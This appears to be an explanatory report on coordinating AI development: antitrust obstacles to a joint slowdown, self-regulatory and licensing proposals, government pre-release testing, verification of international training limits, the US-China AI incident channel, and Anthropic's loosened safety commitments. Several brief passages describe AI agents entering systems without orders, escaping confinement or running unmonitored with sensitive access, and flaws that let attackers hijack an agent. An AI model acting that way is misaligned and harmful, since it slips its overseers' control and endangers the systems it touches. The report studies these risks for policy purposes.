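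The request drew criticism. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that lobbied for new regulations and an exemption at the same time, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He thought the combination could protect the leading companies from competitors. PYMNTS reported that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies shared this worry. Aidan Gomez of Cohere had expressed it when he called Amodei's plan a cartel. Hanley and Rao called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

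Other officials thought an exemption was unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that competition law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. In September, the department was reportedly considering new guidance. It can also issue a business review letter, in which it tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

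Most of the competition experts consulted in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw some use in guidance of this kind. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and justifying them as safety measures. However, guidance protects companies only from the agency that issues it. Customers and state governments can still sue, and courts may find the agency's view persuasive but don't have to follow it. Full protection would have to come from Congress, which has shown little sign of granting it for a slowdown.

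### The Banks–Schiff bill

A narrower exemption has a better chance of becoming law. Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Adam Schiff (Democrat) proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports such legislation because legal uncertainty can deter companies from legitimate security work.

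The bill mostly covers sharing that officials already consider lawful, so its main benefit would be protection from private lawsuits. That could still matter, because a company that learns of a dangerous flaw in a rival's model gains little from reporting it, and even a small chance of a lawsuit may be enough to deter a cautious legal department. The bill wouldn't help developers to slow down together.

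In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress usually passes the bill in December, and it is unclear whether the final text will include the exemption.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the newer name of Musk's xAI) in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all American subscribers. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, and so reduced the value of what subscribers pay for. They say competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers.

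The complaint traces the agreement to July, when employees of several developers signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI और Google के खिलाफ केस दर्ज* (2026). The subscribers don't object if one company slows down by itself or the companies ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

To win, the subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Companies don't break the law just by separately announcing similar plans, and Musk's reply of "Dario is right" doesn't commit his company to anything definite. The subscribers also need to show that they lost something. Anthropic could answer that it released a new version of Opus soon after the essay, and that METR found its development was accelerating.

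SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its dispute to private arbitration, which the subscribers opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By mid-November the judge had refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The decision doesn't settle whether the companies did anything illegal.

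The suit may discourage coordination even if it fails, because the defendants' lawyers will probably advise them to say less to one another about pace. American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Rivals therefore take less legal risk by jointly asking for a compulsory slowdown than by carrying out a voluntary one. This may partly explain why several developers that favour pacing have put so much effort into legislation.

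### A self-regulatory organisation with legal powers

SAFA's planners modelled it on FINRA, which American law requires every brokerage firm to join. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and an industry-funded budget of $1.3 billion. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine them, suspend them or permanently bar them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions. SAFA is voluntary, so a developer it expelled could go on selling the same models.

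Thomas proposes an AI body with FINRA's legal powers. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every developer above certain thresholds, such as computing power or revenue, to join the Frontier Model Forum. Each member would have a seat on the Forum's board alongside independent directors, and fees would pay staff market salaries. For example, if a new model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further safety tests before release. If the developer released the model without them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer.

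Compulsory membership would stop a developer from staying out and free-riding, as the fourth player can in the Amsterdam game. A statute could also let members coordinate on safety without breaking competition law. The rules could keep up with the technology better than legislation does. FINRA, for example, can make minor changes immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them, while larger changes often take a few months.

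Self-regulation in finance has sometimes failed badly. In 1994 researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade higher. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police those dealers, and the SEC later required more outsiders on the boards of such bodies. An AI body might have about a dozen members, each much more powerful than a typical stockbroker, so independent directors and a supervisor willing to act would matter even more than in finance.

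Thomas is less worried that the leading companies would use the rules against newcomers, because a developer that can spend billions of dollars on a model can afford to comply. This is a fair point about the cost of paperwork, but a newcomer could still be at a disadvantage if established rivals on the board write a safety test that happens to suit their own models.

### Licensed verifiers

Another proposal, California's SB 813, would create a commission to set standards and license private "independent verification organizations" to do the checking. The bill was still pending in April 2026. Developers could choose whether to be verified, and those that were would get some protection from lawsuits.

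The scheme can reserve this protection for developers that join. Suppose a developer expects to pay $30 million a year for harm its models cause, and verification costs $10 million and halves that liability. The developer would save $15 million, a net gain of $5 million, even if no rival joined. But victims would receive $15 million less, and the developer would have less reason to prevent the harm. Amodei opposes reducing liability in exchange for compliance in this way.

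A licence could also make auditors more honest. The auditor in the earlier example was honest only if the chance of exposure was above 20 per cent. If exposure also meant losing its licence, and with it ten clients worth 50 each, a 4 per cent chance would be enough. The threat works only if the government is willing to revoke the licence, which is doubtful while so few organisations can do the work. Developers who can choose their verifier will also still tend to prefer a lenient one.

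Thomas's main objection to SB 813 is that participation is voluntary, so a developer that wants to cut corners can stay out. He also thinks the commission would struggle to keep its standards current without the companies' expertise. A related proposal would withdraw the protection from every member of a private body if one member's failure caused the body to lose its certification. Members would then have a reason to watch one another, as American reactor operators do. That pressure would be weak in a body with few members, so Thomas suggests a minimum size.

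The arrangements differ most in whom they bind and what they can do to a developer that breaks the rules:

| | Who has to join | Who sets the standards | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody | Its members | Loss of membership |
| SAFA, as planned | Nobody | SAFA | None announced |
| SB 813 | Nobody | A state commission | Loss of protection from lawsuits |
| Thomas's proposal | Developers above a threshold | The Forum, under a government agency | A ban on operating |

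Federal bills would combine private verifiers with compulsory participation. The original FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan developed, required frontier developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

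By early December Trahan had revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that both bills use private verifiers and would let the government block dangerous models. A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve. Because the limit would be legally binding, companies would not need an agreement that a court could treat as a cartel. Of the three, only SAFE had a Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

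## Government testing institutes and verification between states

No higher authority can force states to join an agreement or keep one, so the institutions they form together are entirely voluntary. But a government can order companies at home to submit their models for testing, or it can ask them to. Britain and the United States both began by asking companies, and built public institutes to do the testing.

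### Why governments test models themselves

A government without its own testers has to rely on the developer, or on an outside evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill. Governments also have classified information that private evaluators lack, and a tester may need it to judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a chemical weapon. Taxes pay the staff of a government institute, so developers don't have to.

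Britain announced its institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed that testing should cover models' potentially harmful capabilities. The United States announced one the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute £100 million, while Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in its first year. Haven (2024) adds in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that leading AI researchers could earn nearly $1 million a year in private companies, far more than an agency usually pays.

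Both institutes later dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's testing as focused on national security, especially hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. The testing continued after Biden's executive order on AI ended, perhaps because both administrations cared about those dangers.

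Governments face a small public goods problem, because each can use the others' test results without testing anything itself. Developers, by contrast, worry that every country will want to run its own test. If ten institutes each tested a new model for ten days, one after another, they would delay its release by more than three months.

An international network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, could help with both problems. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have run joint tests, starting with Meta's openly available Llama 3.1, partly to find out why two teams testing the same model can get different results. If members used the same methods, they could accept one another's results and a developer might need only one test. But the network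 can't force a developer to hand over a model or a member to do its share, and China isn't a member.

### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, explains that these were memorandums of understanding with no legal force. The companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback for making the models safer.

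The governments did not publish the agreements. Haven points out that the announcement did not define which findings would call for action or set any consequence for a company that ignored them. Britain's record was also a reason for caution. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had let Britain's institute test models before release, but OpenAI had shared models after launch, and it was unclear whether the company had shared any before then.

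The companies may have had a motive besides safety. The day before the announcement, California's Assembly passed SB 1047, a bill that would have put legal duties on frontier developers and penalised violations. Sam Altman welcomed the agreement and wrote that it was "important that this happens at the national level", which Jackson read as a dig at the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. The talks must have taken longer than a day, so the vote can't have prompted them, but the agreement gave opponents of a state law a federal alternative to cite.

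OpenAI has reported that in 2025 government testers at CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could, about half the time, take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI wanted its product to be secure, and the repair was quick, so the company had good reason to cooperate. A finding that warranted a two-month delay would strain the agreement more, because the company would lose sales to competitors and CAISI could not require it to wait.

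### The agreements of May 2026 and the June order

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the US government. CAISI would assess the models' capabilities and security before their public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. At least five major developers then had such agreements.

In his executive order of 2 June, Trump then told agencies to design a general framework for testing before release. He had abandoned an earlier draft in May, when technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the signing (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). That draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model (TechTarget, 2026), and the final order reduced this to 30.

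| | August 2024 agreements | May 2026 agreements | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google, Microsoft, xAI | Any developer of a "covered" model that chooses to |
| What the developer provides | Access to major new models | Early versions of models | Access to the covered model |
| When | Before and after release | Before release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
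| Penalty for ignoring a bad result | None announced | None announced | None announced |

A developer may not know in advance whether the order covers its model, because the order leaves the threshold to a classified benchmarking process. The law firm Steptoe expects the order to cover powerful general-purpose models with advanced hacking abilities. Because the tests are secret, developers can't train a model to do well on them, but they will also find it harder to dispute a result.

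The order offers people outside the government more than the earlier agreements did. Trusted partners may get a covered model before the public does. They could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers get the same help. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) warns that in return the government may ask partners to disclose sensitive information and to keep collaborating.

Developers can still refuse testing. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) suggests that taking part may become an industry norm, in which case refusing would look bad to customers and officials. But the norm would be weakest for the models the government most needed to test, because a developer that expected its model to do badly would have the most to gain from refusing.

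If a test under the order goes badly, the government can warn the developer, protect its own computers, decline to buy the model, and ask Congress for a law. The developer decides whether to release the model, as it does when a private evaluator runs the test.

### Why rivals rarely agree to inspections

A government can at least threaten a law when a company refuses a test, but no one can threaten a state that way. Barrett's work on treaties implies that an agreement between states lasts only if none of them gains by leaving. Each state also has to be able to detect cheating by the others. Friendly states can manage this, but a rival might use what its inspectors learn to win the AI race or a war.

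Two rival states would both save money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons, yet such agreements are unusual. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is because, for many weapons, any inspection thorough enough to show that a state is complying would also reveal enough to put that state in danger.

Suppose two states consider a limit on AI training that would be worth 10 to each. A state that secretly breaks the limit gets 30 if the other doesn't notice, but if it is caught, the agreement ends and both get 0. If the chance of detection is *p*, a state that cheats can expect 30 × (1 − *p*), so complying is the better choice only when *p* is above two-thirds.

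Inspection also exposes secrets. Say that inspectors thorough enough to catch every violation would cost the host 12, after subtracting the value of what it learns about its rival. If inspectors half as likely to catch a violation would cost it half as much, the host will accept the agreement as long as 12 × *p* is less than 10, which means up to 83 per cent. Any level of inspection between 67 and 83 per cent will therefore work. If the secrets are worth 20, the host will accept no more than 50 per cent, and the agreement is impossible even though both states would like the limit itself:

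| Gain from undetected cheating | Cost of complete inspection | Detection needed | Most the host will accept | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 67% | 83% | Possible |
| 30 | 20 | 67% | 50% | Impossible |
| 30 | 10 | 67% | 100% | Possible |
| 15 | 20 | 33% | 50% | Possible |

The last two rows show two solutions. Better technology could catch the same violations while exposing half as much, which would reduce the loss from exposure from 20 to 10. Or the states could choose a subject where they would gain less by cheating, so that lighter inspection is enough.

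A state that is ahead in AI has more to lose from inspection than one that is behind, because it reveals a lot and learns little in return. An agreement has to satisfy the more reluctant of the two.

Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in three cases: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers' arms races between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. In the clearest case, Iraq's government feared that inspectors looking for weapons would also learn how to find and overthrow it, and American intelligence did use the UN inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services.

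The evidence from the Cold War is less one-sided. The Soviet Union resisted letting inspectors in for decades, and the 1972 agreement limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, rather than the number of warheads on each missile, which they couldn't. But the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed the United States to station inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile without going inside to watch production. This careful design evidently helped, but relations were also improving, and a Soviet government that felt less threatened had less to fear from inspectors.

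A sceptic could answer that states often reject arms control because they want to win. In the example, the limit would then be worth much less than 10 to one of the states, and no method of inspection would make it worth accepting. Governments rarely say whether they object to the limit itself or doubt that it can be verified, and a government that never wanted an agreement can cite verification as a polite reason to decline.

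AI looks like a hard case on either view. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask how easily an inspector can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the rest of the economy and the armed forces. The same data centre can train a chatbot, design a drug or plan a cyberattack. An inspector may need to see the code to tell which, but code and model weights are easy to copy. An inspector who sees a model's weights might therefore leave with a copy of the model, a risk that doesn't arise when inspectors count missiles.

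### Verification that reveals less

Engineers working on nuclear disarmament had a similar problem. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its design is secret. One solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the object and displays only a green or a red light. It is difficult for both sides to trust the device because either might have tampered with it. Researchers on AI verification also want a way to check compliance with a rule about training without exposing the model.

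The least intrusive methods need no permission. A training run on 100,000 advanced chips uses about 140 megawatts including cooling, which is more than the average draw of 100,000 American homes. Satellite images can show a data centre of this size being built, and spies and electricity records can help confirm what it is, but none of these methods reveals what the chips are computing.

A registry of chips would help with that. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so states could count the chips at the factory and check later that they are where their owners say. One way is to time a chip's reply to a signal. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software to help customers locate their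 chips. But a registry misses smuggled chips, and according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, American officials were investigating a possible smuggling case in November 2026.

Yonadav Shavit (2023) worked out how states could check the training itself, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a short fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
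2. The developer keeps records of its training runs, including the data and the settings.
3. Inspectors pick some chips at random and collect the fingerprints.
4. The developer has to show a training run that would have produced those weights. The verifier repeats small parts of it to see whether they match.

A fingerprint of this kind doesn't reveal the weights. The repetition can take place in a facility that both states trust and from which neither can remove data. Random selection keeps the number of inspections low. If a country has a million registered chips and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who examine 300 chips chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that took part. But the scheme depends on the registry, because inspectors can't choose a chip they don't know exists.

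*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six fairly independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protection. If three layers each had a 40 per cent chance of missing a violation and failed independently, all three would miss it about 6 per cent of the time, so no single layer would have to be very reliable or very intrusive.

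| Method | What it can check | What it may expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, power and trade records | Where large data centres are | Little beyond what spies already learn | In use for other purposes |
| Chip registry, location checks, visits | How many chips there are, and where | Size and layout of data centres | Parts exist, but no registry covers both rivals |
| Devices attached to the chips | How chips exchange data and what they compute | A lot, unless the device filters what it reports | Needs development and hostile testing |
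| Security features inside chips | Whether a chip obeys an agreed rule | Very little if the design works | Needs new or redesigned chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and intentions | Depends on what staff disclose | Possible now, but risky for the staff |

Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build many of these technologies or test them against a determined opponent. Their cost is therefore hard to estimate, but the equipment itself might be affordable. If a monitoring device cost $1,000 and protected a chip worth $30,000, it would add about 3 per cent to the price. A million devices would cost $1 billion, which is a lot for a research project but not for an industry that spends hundreds of billions on computing. Repeating 1 per cent of each training run would add roughly 1 per cent to the computing bill.

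Delay may be the larger problem. A device built into every new chip from 2029 won't check the chips that companies bought in 2026. Developers also keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a training run that needed 100,000 chips would need 12,500 after three years and would be far easier to hide.

States also have to trust the verification hardware. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips contained a backdoor, which the company denied. A government buying chips that report to inspectors could see that feature as a backdoor too. American limits on chip sales add to the problem by encouraging China to build its own chips, which would need their own verification features. The United States would then have the same suspicions about the Chinese chips.

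*Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support work on verification tools, and many of the employees who signed it presumably had these gaps in mind. A government could fund that work before deciding whether it wants an agreement. If the tools already existed, states would find it harder to use verification problems as an excuse for rejecting one.

### The US–China channel and dialogue

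The United States and China have begun with talks and a planned communication channel for AI incidents, both of which need almost no inspection. In September 2026, during trade talks in New York, Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent held the two governments' first dialogue on AI under this arrangement, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Days later, at a summit in Washington, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up the channel and to continue the dialogue in November.

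The channel addresses a real danger. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents breaking into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without anyone having ordered it. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he found it unclear how one government would then assure the other that this was not an attack. The scenario was plausible, since OpenAI's agents had already entered an Australian government portal.

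Both states lose if an accident turns into a conflict, so they have little to gain from cheating on the agreement. Inspection also demands little of them, because each decides what to report and keeps its laboratories closed.

The message may still be hard to believe, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The same trade-off then arises when the channel matters most. To convince the recipient, the sender might have to hand over records of what the agents did and how they escaped, which could reveal how its models work or where its defences are weak.

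Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear which incidents would qualify and what each government would have to tell the other. (The White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.) An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the line.

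Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives some idea of what Beijing wanted next. Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that September's talks had been too short for specifics. It listed three subjects for November:

- a shared way to classify risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, with some consequence for failing to report
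- a larger role for China and other countries in discussions of AI governance

The second would make a telephone line more like an institution. It also raises the problem of detecting unreported incidents, since a government can't penalise a failure to report an incident it doesn't know about.

### Trump's reason for not opening up

As the September summit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he put the American lead at a year or more and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

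This is close to Coe and Vaynman's argument from the leading country's side, because a country with a year's lead has more secrets to lose through inspection than to gain. But Trump also said he didn't want to slow down. If he puts little value on a limit, even verification that protected American secrets would not change his mind. His remarks fit either explanation, or both.

Still, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI gave him more room to approve discussions, though Chan considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. If that confidence did help, a smaller lead could make talks politically riskier, even while making inspection more attractive.

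### What happened in November

Bessent said before the next summit that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself.

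VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. In China's account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's version but less specific. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or what makes a military action "major", and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* raises both questions.

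A promise between two governments to have a person approve each target would be very difficult to verify. An autonomous weapon and one that waits for an officer's approval can be the same machine with different software, and an inspector who read that software would learn how the weapon fights. Giving an officer two seconds to approve each target might also satisfy the wording without changing anything. The promise may still affect how commanders on each side write their own rules, but neither government can count on that.

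The formal dialogue is separate from the presidents' meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place. Neither government appears to have published an outcome by the first week of December, and the channel's rules were not public. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

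On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China objected, but the meeting went ahead. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted AI regulation, though he also told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

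In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri says he thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Their testing bodies could start on this without inspecting each other. Anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models, and CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's in 2025 without needing China's permission. Chinese testers can't download the leading American developers' closed models, so an exchange of results would be uneven. An exchange of methods would be fairer, but it couldn't include every test, because a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains information about building one. The first shared tests would more likely check whether agents stay inside the systems their developers put them in.

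## How commitments are weakened or dropped

A developer can rewrite its own safety framework whenever its leaders agree, so a commitment can end without anyone openly breaking it. The company may interpret the wording more narrowly, miss a deadline, make the commitment depend on what its rivals do, or withdraw it in a new version. Anthropic keeps old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online and logs the changes, so outsiders can see where it has weakened commitments more easily than they can with most developers. Its record may therefore look worse than those of companies that publish less, even if it keeps its commitments as often.

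### Narrow readings and missed dates

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, and published a safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the release was experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI's reason was reasonable, because it already had stronger models, but a company that decides which of its releases need a safety report can justify omitting almost any of them.

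xAI missed a date it had set itself. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and planned to finish it within three months, but the final version did not appear until August. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, which also followed in August. By then people had been using the model for about six weeks, so the report came too late for anyone to object before the release.

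Anthropic's lapses were smaller, and it disclosed them itself. Anthropic (2026) admits in its public log that during the policy's first year it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company judged the risk minimal and extended the limit to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. That reason was sensible, but the company could make the change without outside approval.

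Anthropic later made two changes to the policy shortly before they would have mattered. Level 3 of the policy's numbered safeguards requires Anthropic to block help with weapons such as bioweapons and to protect its model weights from criminals and other non-state thieves. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, calling it needlessly complex, though it described some of the abilities that would call for stronger protection.

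On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against insiders with access to the systems that handle model weights. Previously the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor and activated level 3 safeguards for the first time later that month.

### Four versions of a promise to pause

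In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to make them safe. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It added in a footnote that catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose such a risk. The company could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments.

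By version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a different footnote allowed what the first had ruled out. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would be adding only a little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The promise about finances had also shrunk to one about preparing "internal stakeholders" for a possible pause. The revision of February 2026 therefore completed a change that had begun earlier:

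| Version | If Anthropic's safeguards aren't ready | If a close rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Use stopgaps, or withdraw the model and pause training of equally capable ones | Might lower its own safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Publish the risks and its reasons for going ahead | No promise to delay |
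| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, but "would strongly consider pausing" | As in 3.0 |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. They apply once a model is "highly capable", roughly meaning that it could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own precautions match theirs.

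Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic thought such a race likely enough that it rewrote its policy to account for it, and outsiders would probably want a promise most in that situation.

Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* were stricter in some ways. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The Trust is an independent group that can elect a majority of the board, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). The policy's July wording about pausing is a statement of intent, since the company can strongly consider a pause and then not pause.

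### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that AI risk is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while the rest continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reported that an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

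In the announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out.
- **Little government action.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Washington had instead turned towards competitiveness and growth.
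- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND had judged its highest security standard for model weights "currently not possible", and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always have met them. It said it changed the policy openly instead because loose definitions would have defeated the policy's purpose. The old promise also put pressure on the staff who assess models not to find one dangerous, because that finding could stop the company's main business. Anthropic's account does not discuss this effect at length.

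The new version relies more on disclosure. Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it grades itself against. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are already dangerous, its board and the Trust must both approve the report. One report from August, covered in *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), included a case of AI agents running without monitoring while they had access to sensitive resources. Readers of such a report learn about a danger, but they can no longer point to a rule that would make the company stop, as they could under the old promise.

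### The critics' answer

Critics mostly accept that a lone pause would have serious drawbacks, but they object that Anthropic knew this in 2023, promised one anyway, and benefited from the trust it gained. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi thanked the company for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep the promise. But he argued that people had relied on it, and that future agreements between companies and governments would now be harder. In a second post, he objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one.

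The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, argued in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* that looser commitments speed up development, and that faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accused it of using its safety reputation to win over investors, staff and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suited it. They concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 prominent signatories at first, and there were soon more than 1,000.

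The signatories disagree about many other issues. They include the physicist Max Tegmark, who advocates slower AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants it to go faster. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* notes that both camps supported the campaign. Some signatories also have commercial interests in AI, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI.

Anthropic announced the February revision and explained it at length, so the word "quietly" is unfair to it. The word fits the earlier footnotes better, although these were public too. The accusation of racing is harder to answer, because Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude can help build the next and described this as a competitive advantage. Anthropic would probably reply that a careful company has to stay at the frontier to influence what happens there. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September,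 thought this belief kept his colleagues "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026).

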